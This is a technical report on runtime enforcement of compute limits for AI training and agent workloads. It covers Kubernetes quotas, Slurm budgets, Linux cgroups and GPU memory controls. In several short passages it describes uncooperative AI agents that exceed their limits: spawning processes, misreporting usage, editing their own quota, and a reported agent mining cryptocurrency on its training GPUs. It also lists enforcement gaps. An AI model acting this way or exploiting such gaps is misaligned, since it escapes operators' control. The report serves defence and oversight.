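# Enforcing Compute Limits on AI Workloads at Runtime

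## What a compute limit is, and who might exceed it

Training an AI model, or running one for users, takes processors, memory, electricity and time, and many organisations use machines they share with others. A compute limit is a rule on how much of these resources one piece of work may use. Universities set limits so that one group's jobs do not crowd out another's. Cloud companies set them to contain faults and unpaid bills. In an AI agent, a language model chooses its own actions and carries them out with software tools. Firms that deploy agents set limits because an agent may start work that nobody planned. Enforcement at runtime means that the infrastructure checks, confines or stops the work while it is requesting or using resources, so auditing usage afterwards does not count.

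In this report, a workload is a program or group of programs that someone runs for one purpose, such as a training run or an agent with its tools. Its compute envelope is the full set of limits on which resources it may use, how much at once, how much in total, and until when. A training run's envelope might be 64 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI), 80 gigabytes of memory on each, and 72 hours of running time.

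The numbers in an envelope are either rate caps or cumulative budgets. A rate cap limits use at any one moment, for example to eight GPUs. A cumulative budget limits total use over a period, for example to 100 dollars or 5,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour). Neither can replace the other. With a rate cap of 64 GPUs and no budget, a team can still use about 560,000 GPU-hours in a year. If a team has a budget of 5,000 GPU-hours but no rate cap, it can take 5,000 GPUs for an hour and leave none for anyone else.

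Slurm, a program that queues and starts jobs on research clusters, has separate settings for a rate cap and a cumulative budget. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, the page of Slurm's documentation that covers them, when a group reaches its rate cap, its new jobs wait until older ones release their GPUs. When a group exhausts its cumulative budget, Slurm kills the running jobs that draw on it. Slurm also counts past usage less over time, with a half-life that the administrator chooses, so a budget that looks like a fixed total may be a limit on recent use. An administrator who wants a fixed total has to turn this decay off.

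### Units, and how loosely they convert

GPU count and memory describe what a workload holds at a given moment. GPU-hours add up the time it held each chip, whether or not the chip was busy. Regulators count the floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examines how to measure this for the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For agents that call a language model over a network, the usual units are tokens (the word fragments that the model reads and writes) and money.

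Converting GPU-hours into FLOP takes two further facts: how fast the chip could go, and how much of that speed the workload achieves. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, gives the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the fraction of that peak in actual use. Take 64 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs for 72 hours, with a peak of about 989 teraFLOP per second (989 × 10¹²) and 40 percent utilisation:

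64 × 72 = 4,608 GPU-hours, or about 16.6 million GPU-seconds

16.6 million × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is roughly one fifteen-hundredth of the AI Act's threshold.

Both added facts, utilisation and peak throughput, are uncertain. Erben and colleagues report that utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20 and 60 percent, because chips wait for data to move through memory and for earlier steps to finish. Peak throughput depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. According to NVIDIA (2022), moving from 16-bit formats to the 8-bit format FP8 doubles the H100's throughput. NVIDIA's data sheet lists 1,979 teraFLOP per second for 16-bit work, with an asterisk. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, the starred values assume sparsity, a technique that skips part of the arithmetic, and the values without it are half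 as large. Using the starred value in the formula for work without sparsity therefore doubles the answer.

With the peaks without sparsity that Lockwood lists for each format, the same 4,608 GPU-hours come out as follows.

| Number format | Peak, teraFLOP per second | FLOP at 20% utilisation | FLOP at 40% | FLOP at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 495 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 4.9 × 10²¹ |
| FP16 or BF16 (16-bit) | 989 | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 9.8 × 10²¹ |
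| FP8 (8-bit) | 1,979 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.0 × 10²² |

The spread across the table is twelvefold, or sixfold without TF32. The Commission's rule doesn't narrow this spread, because it counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic therefore doubles the official count for the same hours on the same chips.

The loose conversion between units matters when an operator cares about one unit but can enforce a limit only in another. Suppose an operator wants to cap a job at 10²² FLOP but the cluster can count only GPU-hours. To guarantee that no job exceeds the cap, the operator has to assume 8-bit arithmetic at full peak speed, which allows about 1,400 GPU-hours. An ordinary 16-bit job at 40 percent utilisation would then stop after a fifth of the arithmetic the cap permits. A larger allowance would let that job finish, but a faster 8-bit job could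 then exceed the cap.

Another way to estimate training compute, in FLOP, is from the model instead of the chips. It is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of active parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods usually agreed and differed by at most a factor of two. The Commission asks that reported totals be accurate to within 30 percent. An error of that size may be tolerable in a legal notification, but it makes the estimate a poor basis for deciding at which minute to stop a job.

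The legal total also covers different work from what a cluster runs. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. It excludes evaluations, as well as experiments whose results the developer discards. All of this work runs on the same GPUs, and a GPU-hour counter can't separate the hours that count toward the legal total from those that don't.

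Tokens and money don't convert reliably to operations either. Erben and colleagues approximate a model's compute as two operations per active parameter for each token it processes, so a million tokens from a model with 400 billion active parameters take fifty times as many operations as a million tokens from one with 8 billion. The price per token also varies with the hardware. NVIDIA cites benchmarks from April 2026 in which the open model GPT-OSS-120B cost about nine cents per million tokens on an H100 and two cents on the newer B200, though the serving software also differed. At those prices, $100 would buy about 1.1 billion tokens on the H100 and 5 billion on the B200.

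### One job, five places to act

A quota is the limit that a cluster or cloud records for a team, project or account and checks when someone requests resources. Suppose a team's quota allows 64 GPUs at once and 5,000 GPU-hours in total, and the team submits the 72-hour job from the example above. The job passes through five stages (request, decision, grant, metering and response), and a limit can take effect at each.

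The request is only a claim about what the job needs, and people pad it. According to *Diamond Agent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), supercomputer users ask for more than necessary so that a job will not fail after a long wait in the queue. The paper's system, which lets an AI agent run jobs on several supercomputers, accepts a range instead of a single figure, from the least that would work to the most that would help. An AI assistant may draft the range, and the system validates the draft before the request proceeds.

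At the decision stage, admission control accepts or rejects the request before the workload receives any resources. Here, 64 GPUs are within the rate cap, and 4,608 GPU-hours are within the budget. In Diamond Agent, fixed rules make this check without involving the AI. When Xie and colleagues deliberately requested at least 200 gigabytes of memory per accelerator, more than any site offered, the rules rejected the request at every site.

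The grant is the compute a workload receives, which can be less than it requested. Diamond Agent starts from the top of the requested range and reduces the amount to what is free, but never below the stated minimum. The operating system and hardware must then keep the workload within its grant.

Metering measures a third quantity, what the workload used. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, an inference job (a model answering queries) finished in 146 seconds when it received 16 processor cores along with its GPU, and in 148 seconds when it received two. For practical purposes the job needed only two of the 16 cores it had used on paper.

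The response is what the system does when the meter reaches the limit, which can be to issue a warning, queue the job, refuse it or kill it. If the team had already spent 1,000 of its 5,000 GPU-hours, Slurm in its ordinary mode would still start the 72-hour run, because it starts any job as long as some budget remains. It would then kill the run, unfinished, when the budget ran out after 62.5 hours. SchedMD documents an option called "safe" under which Slurm launches a job only if the remaining budget covers it to the end. This is close to the first half of reservation and settlement, a method in which the system reserves the most compute an action could use before it starts and afterwards replaces that figure with the measured use. Without a reservation, how closely the system can enforce the limit depends on how quickly the meter registers use. Sixty-four GPUs use a little over one GPU-hour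 every minute, and the overshoot is whatever they use between crossing the limit and stopping.

### Three kinds of breach

The phrase "exceeding a compute limit" covers three different events, and a control that catches one may miss the others.

An excessive request is a request for more than the quota allows. It is the easiest to detect, since the check needs only the request and the quota record. It does no harm if admission control works, because no resources have been allocated.

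An overrun is use beyond what was granted, such as a process whose memory keeps growing, a job that continues past its end time, or an agent that starts more helpers than its budget covers. The original request may have been within the limit, so admission control can't catch the overrun. An operator has to either measure use on the machine or run a mechanism there that prevents the excess. Measurement is not always possible. Erben and colleagues note that when several processes share one GPU, current tools cannot split its utilisation between them, so an operator can see that the chip is busy but not which process is responsible. Giving each workload its own GPU solves this but leaves some hardware idle.

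In an unauthorised use, a workload stays within its compute grant but uses it for something nobody approved. For example, a team might train a language model on GPUs granted for medical imaging. In one case that drew wide attention, an AI agent mined cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for its own training. Foster (2026) distinguishes capability from authority in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*: an agent that is able to spend money is not thereby authorised to spend it in pursuit of every goal. Quotas record only how much compute is used, but authority depends on the purpose. A detector therefore needs to know what the workload is doing, such as which programs are running and where they connect, and what the owner approved. Utilisation figures are not enough because, as Erben and colleagues point out, they do not separate training from inference when both run on the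 same device.

### Four parties a limit may face

A control's value also depends on who might exceed the limit. The four parties below differ in what they control.

A faulty workload exceeds its limit by accident and controls only its own execution. It may leak memory, hang, or retry a failed call for hours. Foster describes an agent that monitors a cloud deployment and responds to an anomaly by provisioning more resources, where the cost becomes visible only after the budget is spent. Almost any limit enforced outside the program will stop such a fault if it acts quickly enough.

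An uncooperative workload controls the same things but may act against the limit. It can start further processes, open network connections, call paid services and misreport its own usage. Examples include malicious software and an AI agent that treats the limit as an obstacle to finishing its task. Foster explains that agents are difficult in this respect because they plan their actions while running, so nobody can inspect a finished plan beforehand. He argues that agents should reason about their budgets and scale back as the money runs low. That would help with an agent that is trying to comply, but otherwise the limit has to be enforced from outside the agent's reach. It then holds only under complete mediation, meaning that every use of the resource passes through the check.

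A tenant is a customer or team that runs workloads on machines controlled by someone else. With valid credentials, the tenant decides what to request, which code to run, how to divide work among jobs and accounts, and what to tell the provider about its purpose. It does not control the kernel, the scheduler or the usage records. A dishonest tenant has little need to break a technical control when it can submit requests that each look proper. The remedy is to add up use across all of a customer's jobs and accounts. An agent running as a workload has the tenant's powers as well as its own if it holds its owner's cloud keys.

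The operator controls the machines and their system software, including every mechanism described so far. In Slurm, the administrator sets the limits, can change them with immediate effect, and can apply a usage factor that scales how much each job counts towards its budget. With a factor of zero, which might be used for a free testing queue, a job adds no timed usage. The cluster's own records therefore cannot prove to an outsider, such as a regulator or a foreign government, that the operator kept to a limit. That proof has to rest on something the operator cannot rewrite, and the main candidate is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by the hardware about the software and settings it is running.

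## Checking requests before resources are granted

A compute limit is easiest to enforce at admission control, before a workload starts, because there is nothing yet to stop or clean up. Clusters and clouds keep a record of the resources each team holds and check every new request against it. Whether this enforces the limit depends on how the system updates the record when requests arrive together, which resources the record counts, and who is allowed to edit it.

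### The quota check in Kubernetes

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a cluster of machines, and many companies train and serve AI models on it. Its unit of work is the pod, one or more packaged programs that run together on one machine. Teams work in separate namespaces (named divisions of the cluster), and an administrator limits a namespace's resources by creating a ResourceQuota object in it. An example in the Kubernetes documentation page *Resource Quotas* caps a namespace at four NVIDIA GPUs with the line `requests.nvidia.com/gpu: 4`.

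Suppose the team already has three GPUs in use and a user submits a pod that requests one more. The request goes to the API server, the program that receives all requests to create or change objects in the cluster. Its quota check reads the namespace's record (limit 4, used 3), adds the request and compares the total with the limit. The total is within the limit, so the API server raises the recorded use to 4 and creates the pod. If another pod requests one GPU, the total would be five, so the API server rejects it with the HTTP status 403 Forbidden and a message naming the limit the pod would exceed. All this happens before the scheduler, a separate program, picks a machine for the pod.

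Users often submit a Deployment instead, which is an instruction to keep a set number of identical pods running. Kubernetes accepts the Deployment even if the quota has no room for all of its pods. In iximiuz Labs' training exercise *Deploy blocked*, a Deployment scaled to five pods stays at two. The other three are never created, so the error appears on the object that tried to create them rather than on any pod.

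The record counts the processors that pods request, which can be fewer than they use. A pod can request one processor, which the scheduler reserves for it, and have a ceiling of four, which it may reach when the machine is idle. In the original design, described in Kubernetes' *Admission control plugin*, only the request counts towards the quota. In the document's example, three pods that fit a quota of four processors can together use nine at busy times. The designers considered actual use too volatile to track. Current versions can also cap the sum of the ceilings, which prevents pods from exceeding the quota in this way. GPUs don't have this problem because Kubernetes does not let pods overcommit them.

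Kubernetes counts a pod against its namespace's quota as soon as the API server accepts it, even if the pod never runs. Chekrygin (2025), in *Deferred ResourceQuota Validation and Usage Tracking*, describes a namespace in which two waiting pods have used up the quota of two processors, so Kubernetes rejects a third pod while nothing is running. He proposes counting processors and memory only once the scheduler has placed a pod. That would waste less quota, but he acknowledges that several pods could pass the check before the recorded total caught up. To prevent this, he would keep a running estimate of usage that deliberately errs on the high side. He would also have to restrict who may assign a pod directly to a machine, since that pod would bypass the scheduler's check. The current design wastes quota, but it puts the check in the API server, which users must go through to create pods,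 as complete mediation requires.

### Two requests for the last GPU

Suppose a team limited to four GPUs is using three, and two users each request one more at the same moment. If both checks read the current count as three, each calculates a new total of four and passes, and the team ends up with five GPUs.

Kubernetes prevents this with a technique called compare-and-swap: a write succeeds only if the record has not changed since the writer read it. Each record has a version number. If both checks read "3 used, version 17", the first writes "4 used" on condition that the version is still 17, which creates version 18. The second write has the same condition, so it fails. Its check starts again from the new record, finds that 4 + 1 exceeds the limit of 4, and rejects the pod. According to Kubernetes' design document, this creates a bottleneck, which the designers accepted on purpose.

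The API server also updates the total before it creates the pod. According to the Kubernetes documentation for the quota plugin's code, the server must save the new total to persistent storage. If something fails between the two steps, the recorded use is too high, which leaves the team with less available quota but doesn't break the limit. A background controller recounts what exists and corrects the total. It also lowers the total after a deletion, because the admission check cannot confirm that a deletion succeeded.

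On a busy cluster the record may change during every attempt. *Conflicts on update don't count as retry* (maruina, 2025), a patch description, explains that the check makes up to three attempts before it returns an error to the client. That error is 409 Conflict. Unlike a 403, it means that the pod may well fit and the client should send the request again. In 2021 the operators of a shared cluster running OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, reported on Red Hat Bugzilla that about half of their users ran into such errors. One tester produced them fairly consistently by creating several objects at once. A Red Hat engineer blamed a single quota object that covered more than 20 kinds of resource, which made unrelated requests collide, and suggested splitting it. The original design document had recommended one quota object per namespace, for speed.

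In *Conflict error when creating resources due to resource quota conflict (409)*, Karis (2021) reported the same error under an ordinary ResourceQuota. Red Hat closed the report as not a bug because Kubernetes requires clients to retry. The error is a nuisance for users, but the limit holds because the API server does not create a pod if its quota update fails.

### What Dynamic Resource Allocation counts

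For years, Kubernetes handled GPUs through device plugins. A plugin on each machine reported how many interchangeable GPUs were available, and a pod requested a number of them. Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA) instead lets a pod describe the device it needs. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Resource Allocation*, the core of DRA has been stable since version 1.35, and operators can no longer turn it off.

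Allocation starts when the GPU's driver publishes a list of the devices on each machine and their attributes. An administrator or the driver defines device classes, such as "high-performance GPU". A user then writes a claim that names a class and may add conditions. According to Kubernetes' description of the process, the scheduler looks for a machine with a free device that matches the claim, records the allocation in the claim and sends the pod to that machine. The driver there then gives the pod access to the device.

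A quota can now count devices by class. For example, the entry `examplegpu.deviceclass.resource.k8s.io/devices: 4` limits a namespace to four devices of the class examplegpu. Users can also request the same devices the older way, as a plain number of GPUs. Kubernetes 1.37 made these older-style requests for DRA devices stable, so existing workloads can move to DRA without changes. Kubernetes counts devices requested either way towards either quota, so users can't get four GPUs with each kind of request. Only the older kind of quota also counts GPUs that a device plugin supplies, so it is the safer choice while a cluster is migrating to DRA.

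A quota by class names particular classes, so the administrator has to add an entry for each new class, which can be zero for teams that should not have it. The number of devices is also a less reliable measure of compute than it used to be, because a device may be a whole GPU or a partition of one. A claim can also list alternatives, a feature that Kubernetes 1.36 made stable. The project's example is an H100 or, failing that, an older A100. Two teams with the same quota of four devices may therefore have very different amounts of compute.

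DRA is also spreading to ordinary processors and memory, but Kubernetes does not yet fully account for resources claimed this way. The Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-5517* describes a scheduler that allocates more processor capacity than a machine has, because its usual totals leave out what pods claim through DRA. The feature meant to fix this was still in early testing in version 1.37. Until it matures, operators who need firm processor limits have reason not to allocate processors through DRA.

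### Holding a whole job until there is room

ResourceQuota accepts or rejects each pod separately. That suits a web service, which can run with fewer copies, but a training job may need all of its pods at once. Two such jobs can each get half of the pods they need and then block each other. Kueue, a queueing system for Kubernetes, holds a job back until its whole request fits the quota.

Kueue's *Dynamic Resource Allocation* describes three ways of counting devices against a quota. By default, every device counts as one, so a small partition uses as much quota as a full GPU. An administrator can instead set the quota in a unit such as gigabytes of GPU memory, using figures that the driver publishes for each partition. If a request could match partitions of different sizes, Kueue counts the largest, so a request for two partitions that may have 10 or 20 gigabytes each uses 40 gigabytes of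 quota. The third method is for GPUs that several workloads share through software. Users state how much capacity they want, and Kueue rounds that figure the way the device does, so that a workload can't receive more capacity than Kueue counted.

Kueue can admit a job even when no machine can run it. For example, if a quota of eight GPUs covers two machines with four GPUs each, Kueue can admit a job whose pod needs six, because the quota has room. Neither machine can run the pod, so it waits while the job holds six GPUs of quota. This wastes quota but doesn't exceed it. Kueue can evict jobs whose pods don't become ready in time, and an experimental feature checks individual machines before admission.

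Kueue has an experimental setting, off by default, that lets administrators exempt minor devices such as network cards from quota. Its documentation warns that a GPU class listed there by mistake won't be subject to quota. A pod that reaches the scheduler without going through Kueue doesn't count against Kueue's quota either. A ResourceQuota on the namespace, set at or slightly above Kueue's quota, gives the operator a second limit that doesn't depend on the queue.

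### Budgets over time in Slurm

ResourceQuota and Kueue set rate caps, so they don't limit a team's total use over time. An administrator can make Kubernetes refuse pods that have no deadline by setting their quota to zero, but the team can still submit a new pod as soon as the old one ends.

Slurm can also limit the total, in GPU-minutes. Suppose a team has 1,200 GPU-minutes left and submits a job that needs 8 GPUs for 180 minutes. The job could use

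8 × 180 = 1,440 GPU-minutes

which is 240 more than the team has. Slurm's ordinary mode would kill the job after 150 minutes, while the "safe" mode holds it in the queue. Slurm's source code has separate outcomes for a job that exceeds the limit by itself and for one that is unsafe only in combination with earlier use, and this job is of the second sort if the original budget was larger than 1,440. The team can resubmit it with a time limit of 150 minutes or with six GPUs for 200 minutes, or ask for a larger budget.

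The calculation is reliable because Slurm ends a job at the time limit its user stated, so the job can use at most its number of GPUs multiplied by that limit. SchedMD documents a separate limit on the GPU-minutes that a team's running jobs could still use before they reach their time limits. When the team reaches this limit, Slurm starts none of its waiting jobs until some running ones finish. An administrator can use this to stop one team from occupying much of the cluster for weeks, even if the team's total budget would allow it.

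Slurm can apply a usage factor to count use in some queues at a higher rate, but safe mode's check ignores this factor unless the administrator sets an additional flag. If 1,200 GPU-minutes remain in the budget, a job that needs 8 GPUs for 150 minutes passes the check, even in a queue that counts use double. The job then adds 2,400 GPU-minutes to the recorded use and exceeds the budget by 1,200, because safe mode doesn't kill running jobs for exceeding a limit.

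None of these limits applies until the administrator turns enforcement on, and the cumulative one also requires a particular priority plugin. One administrator reported on SchedMD's mailing list that a user with a limit of 10,000 GPU-minutes had used 184,311 in about two weeks of January 2024, even though safe mode was on and the decay of past usage was off. In another SchedMD thread, *Terminating Jobs based on GrpTRESMins*, a user found that the total rose only when a job finished, so Slurm refused new jobs but did not stop those already running. Both reports come from individual sites, and either problem could be a configuration error, but they are a good reason to test a new limit with one job that should be refused and another that should be killed.

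### Cloud accounts

Cloud providers run a similar check on each customer account. Each account is allowed a certain number of machines or GPUs of a given type, usually per region, and the customer has to ask the provider for more. These limits are normally rate caps, so they don't limit the bill for machines that run all month. Their advantage over a quota inside the customer's own cluster is that the provider keeps the record, so neither the customer's administrator nor an agent with the customer's credentials can edit it, although either may be able to apply for an increase. Because the limit applies to the account and not the person, a customer could still get around it by splitting work across several accounts.

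Simultaneous requests can also compete for the last machine in a cloud. *A lock-free quota implementation*, a proposal for OpenStack, the open-source software that many private clouds run on, describes load tests in which many users started machines at once. Updates to the quota records repeatedly conflicted across the database servers, and the retries slowed the whole system. The proposal recommends fixing this with compare-and-swap, the method Kubernetes uses.

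### Gaps and what closes them

If an administrator lowers a team's quota from four GPUs to two while the team is using four, Kubernetes lets the team keep all four and only refuses new requests. To get the GPUs back, an operator also has to delete pods. Slurm treats lowered limits the same way, but if the administrator deletes the record that links a user to an account, it cancels all of that user's running and waiting jobs at once. Administrators can use this deletion as an emergency stop, though it cannot spare individual jobs.

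The recorded total can also fall while a workload is still running. Kubernetes stops counting a deleted pod toward the quota once its grace period has run out, according to code that Chekrygin reproduces. This can happen when the pod's machine has dropped off the network. The developers did this so that a team could replace pods it had lost. But if only the connection has failed, the old pod may still be computing while its replacement uses the freed quota. To be sure the limit holds, the operator has to confirm that the lost machine is off or isolated before reassigning the pod's quota.

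A Kubernetes quota may not limit a pod that doesn't specify how much of a resource it needs. If the quota covers processors or memory, Kubernetes can reject such a pod. For other resources it ignores such pods, so a quota on temporary disk space has no effect on a pod that doesn't request any. A LimitRange object fixes this, in the cases it covers, by adding default amounts to pods that lack them. Slurm has a similar problem with GPU models. If an administrator limits users to one GPU of a certain model, Slurm doesn't apply that limit to requests that don't specify a model. SchedMD calls this a design limitation and supplies a short script that rejects any GPU request without a model.

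Kubernetes lets companies attach their own API servers to a cluster, but the core system doesn't enforce its quotas on the number of objects for objects that those servers manage. Each attached server has to do that itself. If it creates ordinary pods, they still count toward the core system's quotas. If it starts work somewhere else, such as virtual machines at a cloud provider, the operator should assume that no limit applies until that server enforces its own.

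A namespace with no ResourceQuota has no such limit. The administrator therefore needs to create the quota together with the namespace and control who may create namespaces. The API server can also be configured to reject chosen kinds of pod, such as those with a high priority, unless the namespace has a quota that covers them.

Whoever can edit the quota object can lift the limit. Kubernetes' documentation advises administrators to restrict the right to change or delete it, for example with an admission policy that refuses such edits. This matters most when an AI agent works with its team's credentials, since an agent that may edit everything in the namespace may edit its own limit too. The protection also has to cover less direct ways of changing the outcome:

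- Some clusters run a program that raises a team's quota when demand grows. Unless that program has a ceiling of its own, a workload can increase its limit by asking for more.
- A DRA claim marked for administrator access can reach GPUs that other pods are using. Kubernetes accepts such claims only in namespaces with a special label, so the right to set that label needs the same protection as the quota.
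- The operator can switch off the quota check in the API server's configuration. No control inside the cluster prevents that.

### Denied requests as evidence

A rejected request uses no compute, but it shows that someone or something tried to obtain more than its limit. Kubernetes can record the attempt in its audit log. Its API server generates an audit event at each stage of a request, and the administrator writes a policy that determines which events to keep. The Metadata level records the user, time, object type and action. The Request level adds the request body, which shows how many GPUs were requested for the pod. KubeDojo's *Module 6.1*, a training course, lists further fields for the source address and response status, and warns that the address is weak evidence of who sent the request.

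Denials may be missing from the log. According to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, the default level is None, and the first rule that matches a request determines how much the server records. A rule near the top of the list that keeps a noisy account out of the log therefore keeps out its denials too. Kubernetes returns 403 both when a request exceeds a quota and when a user lacks permission for an action, so an analyst has to look for "exceeded quota" in the message. A 409 means that updates conflicted, and it shouldn't be counted as a quota denial. For pods that belong to a Deployment, the user in the log is the Kubernetes controller that tried to create them, so the analyst has to trace the Deployment back to the person or agent that submitted it.

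Many denials have a harmless cause. The Jenkins bug report *Excessive Node creation/deletion when hitting Resource Quotas* describes a namespace limited to 300 pods, all in use. In every cycle of its queue, Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software, registered a new worker, requested one more pod, was denied and removed the worker. When the queue was long, this slowed Jenkins considerably. The workaround was to enter the same limit in Jenkins' own settings, so that it stopped requesting pods once it reached the limit.

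A loop like this repeats the same request regardless of the answer, while someone probing a limit tends to change the request. The signs below are inferences from how the check works, not measured detection rates.

| | Misconfigured retry loop | Sustained probing |
|---|---|---|
| Size of request | The same each time | Varies, often closing in on the limit |
| Target | One namespace and one resource | Several namespaces, GPU classes or priority levels |
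| Account | One that normally creates pods | One that rarely does, or several in turn |
| Timing | Regular, beginning when the quota fills up or a configuration changes | Irregular, or continuing after capacity is free |
| Other events | None of note | Attempts to change quotas, labels or permissions |
| When capacity becomes free | The request succeeds and the denials stop | Larger or different requests follow |

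Attempts to change quotas or permissions deserve the most weight, because a retry loop would not make them. Variation in request size is weaker evidence, particularly when AI agents submit the jobs. If an agent requests two GPUs, is told that only one is free, and then requests one, it has done what its owner would want. The pattern becomes suspicious if the agent keeps making requests after it has enough for its task, or tries namespaces unrelated to the task.

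An operator can start by comparing the denied request with the configuration of the program that sent it. If the two match, correcting that configuration should end the denials, as it did for Jenkins. If they don't, the operator can check what else the account did in the same period. An absence of denials proves little, because a user or agent with permission to read the quota object can see how much quota is left and stay below it. The log will then contain only accepted requests, whatever the workload does with the GPUs.

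## Holding a running workload to its share of a machine

Admission control cannot limit a workload once it is running. A pod that passed the quota check with a request for four processors and 8 gigabytes of memory may try to use more, and something on the machine has to stop it. On Linux, which most AI servers run, the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces limits on processors and ordinary memory well. It has much less control over GPUs. It can block a workload from using a GPU, but dividing one GPU among several workloads usually depends on the chip, NVIDIA's software or a library inside the workload's own process.

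### Why child processes stay inside the limit

Linux sorts processes into control groups, or cgroups, and applies limits to each group. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's reference documentation for the current version, describes a tree of groups in which every process belongs to exactly one. Administrators and container software set a group's limits by writing numbers into files. Kubernetes creates a group for each pod and, inside it, one for each container.

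When a process starts another process, the kernel puts the new one in the same group as its parent. If an agent runs a compiler and the compiler starts 20 helpers, all of them count towards the agent's limit. A workload therefore can't get more than its share by splitting its work among more processes.

An operator can let a workload create subgroups and divide its share among them, but the limits on the groups above them still apply. If a container may use 8 gigabytes of memory and its agent creates a subgroup with a limit of 100 gigabytes, the processes in that subgroup still get 8 gigabytes at most.

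A process could escape its limits only by moving to a group elsewhere in the tree. Under Heo's conditions, a user without administrator rights can move a process only with write access to the process lists of both the destination group and the nearest group above the old and new positions. The operator grants write access only within the workload's own branch, so a move out of the branch fails. A workload with full administrator rights on the host can rewrite the limits, so they hold only if the operator withholds those rights.

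A new process also starts in its parent's group regardless of which workload it serves. If a workload uses a separate service on the machine, such as the one that launches containers, to run a program, the new process starts in the service's group, outside the workload's limit. The operator can prevent this by denying workloads access to such services, or by making the service place each new process under the limit of the workload that requested it.

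### What the kernel does at each limit

The file `cpu.max` limits processor time with two numbers, an allowance and a period, both in microseconds. The setting `400000 100000` allows 400,000 microseconds of processor time every 100,000 microseconds, the equivalent of four processors running continuously. A group with 16 busy threads on 16 processors uses up the allowance in 25 milliseconds and then waits 75 milliseconds for the next period. The job runs at a quarter of its full speed but loses no work. According to Heo, the limit covers processes under the kernel's normal scheduler but not real-time processes, so the operator also has to control which workloads may request real-time priority.

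Pausing a process doesn't work as well for memory, because a paused process keeps what it holds. The kernel instead counts each piece of memory against the group that first used it until some process releases the memory, even if the process that used it moves to another group. When two groups share a piece of memory, the kernel counts it against only one of them, and Heo describes the choice as indeterminate. A limit on their common parent group covers both.

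A group can have two memory limits. Above `memory.high`, the kernel slows the group's processes and recovers what memory it can from them, such as cached file data. It never kills a process for exceeding this limit, and in extreme conditions usage can keep rising. If usage reaches `memory.max` and the kernel can't recover enough memory, it kills a process in the group. The remaining processes may be useless without the one that was killed, as in a training job whose parts wait for each other. Another setting therefore lets the kernel kill the whole group. Heo recommends `memory.high` as the main control, with a separate program that watches the group and either grants more memory or ends the job.

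Usage can temporarily exceed even the hard limit, `memory.max`, and Heo calls the kernel's tracking of memory use "not completely water-tight", though it covers all the major uses. The limit does have one advantage over a Kubernetes quota, because lowering it affects a workload that is already running. The kernel normally recovers memory from the workload at once and kills processes if that isn't enough, whereas lowering a Kubernetes quota doesn't affect existing pods.

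The number of processes needs its own limit, `pids.max`, because a program that endlessly copies itself can exhaust the machine's supply of process IDs before it uses much memory. At the limit, new processes fail to start and existing ones keep running. An operator can stop everything in a branch of the tree by freezing or killing the whole branch. The kill command also ends processes that are starting at that moment, which matters when an agent keeps launching helpers.

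`cpu.max` caps the processor time a group can use within each short period, and the memory and process limits cap how much it can hold at any moment. None of these limits caps total use over time. The kernel keeps a running total of the processor time each group has used, but no cgroup setting stops a group when that total reaches, say, 100 processor-hours, so a separate program has to read the total and act on it.

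### Limiting GPU memory in the kernel

The limits on ordinary memory don't cover the memory on a GPU. For years, cgroups could only allow or block access to these devices. A small program attached to the group checks each attempt to open a device and can refuse it. Linux 6.14 added a controller named dmem, for device memory. The kernel's *History log of /linux/Documentation/core-api/cgroup.rst* records its arrival in January 2025. In Heo's example, an Intel card has about 8.5 gigabytes of memory, and one group may use about 1.1 gigabytes.

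Lankhorst explains how dmem works in *kernel/cgroup*, the change that introduced it. Before the GPU's driver allocates memory, it calls the controller to charge the amount to the workload's group. If the charge would exceed a group's limit, the controller returns an error and identifies that group. The driver can then move some of that group's data off the GPU and try again.

The limit therefore works only with drivers that support dmem. Intel's xe driver was the first. Ripard (2025), in *[PULL] dmem cgroup*, left out the patch for AMD's driver because that driver's maintainers had not yet approved it. By July 2026, two drivers supported dmem, xe and AMD's amdgpu, according to Hellström (2026), in *[PATCH v8 0/6] Add reclaim to the dmem cgroup controller*. NVIDIA's driver is not one of them, so operators of NVIDIA GPUs need another way to limit memory.

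Hellström's patches also change what happens when an administrator sets a maximum below what the group is already using. The existing code failed without reporting an error. With the patches, the kernel first tries to move data off the GPU and returns an error if it can't free enough memory. On a kernel without this change, an administrator should read the limit back after lowering it.

Dmem limits only memory, so a group within its limit can still keep the GPU's processors fully busy. It also doesn't determine whose memory limit GPU data counts against when that data sits in the machine's ordinary memory. Airlie, the maintainer of Linux's graphics code, describes such a case in his slides *drm/cgroup memory management*. Process B needs room on the GPU, so the driver moves process A's data into ordinary memory. If the kernel counts that data against A's limit, B's request may push A over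 it. If the kernel counts it against B's limit, B loses part of its allowance to data it doesn't own, and the data will return to the GPU anyway when A next runs. The patches Airlie describes count ordinary memory only when a process first allocates it, and he leaves the treatment of evicted data as an open question. Chanudet (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/2] cgroup/dmem*, proposes letting administrators count a device's memory towards the ordinary memory limit as well.

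### Ways to divide a GPU

The simplest policy gives each workload whole GPUs. The workload can use all the memory and processing power of its own GPUs, and the kernel blocks its access to the others. Because workloads don't share a GPU, there are no limits to enforce within one. However, a small model server may leave most of its GPU idle.

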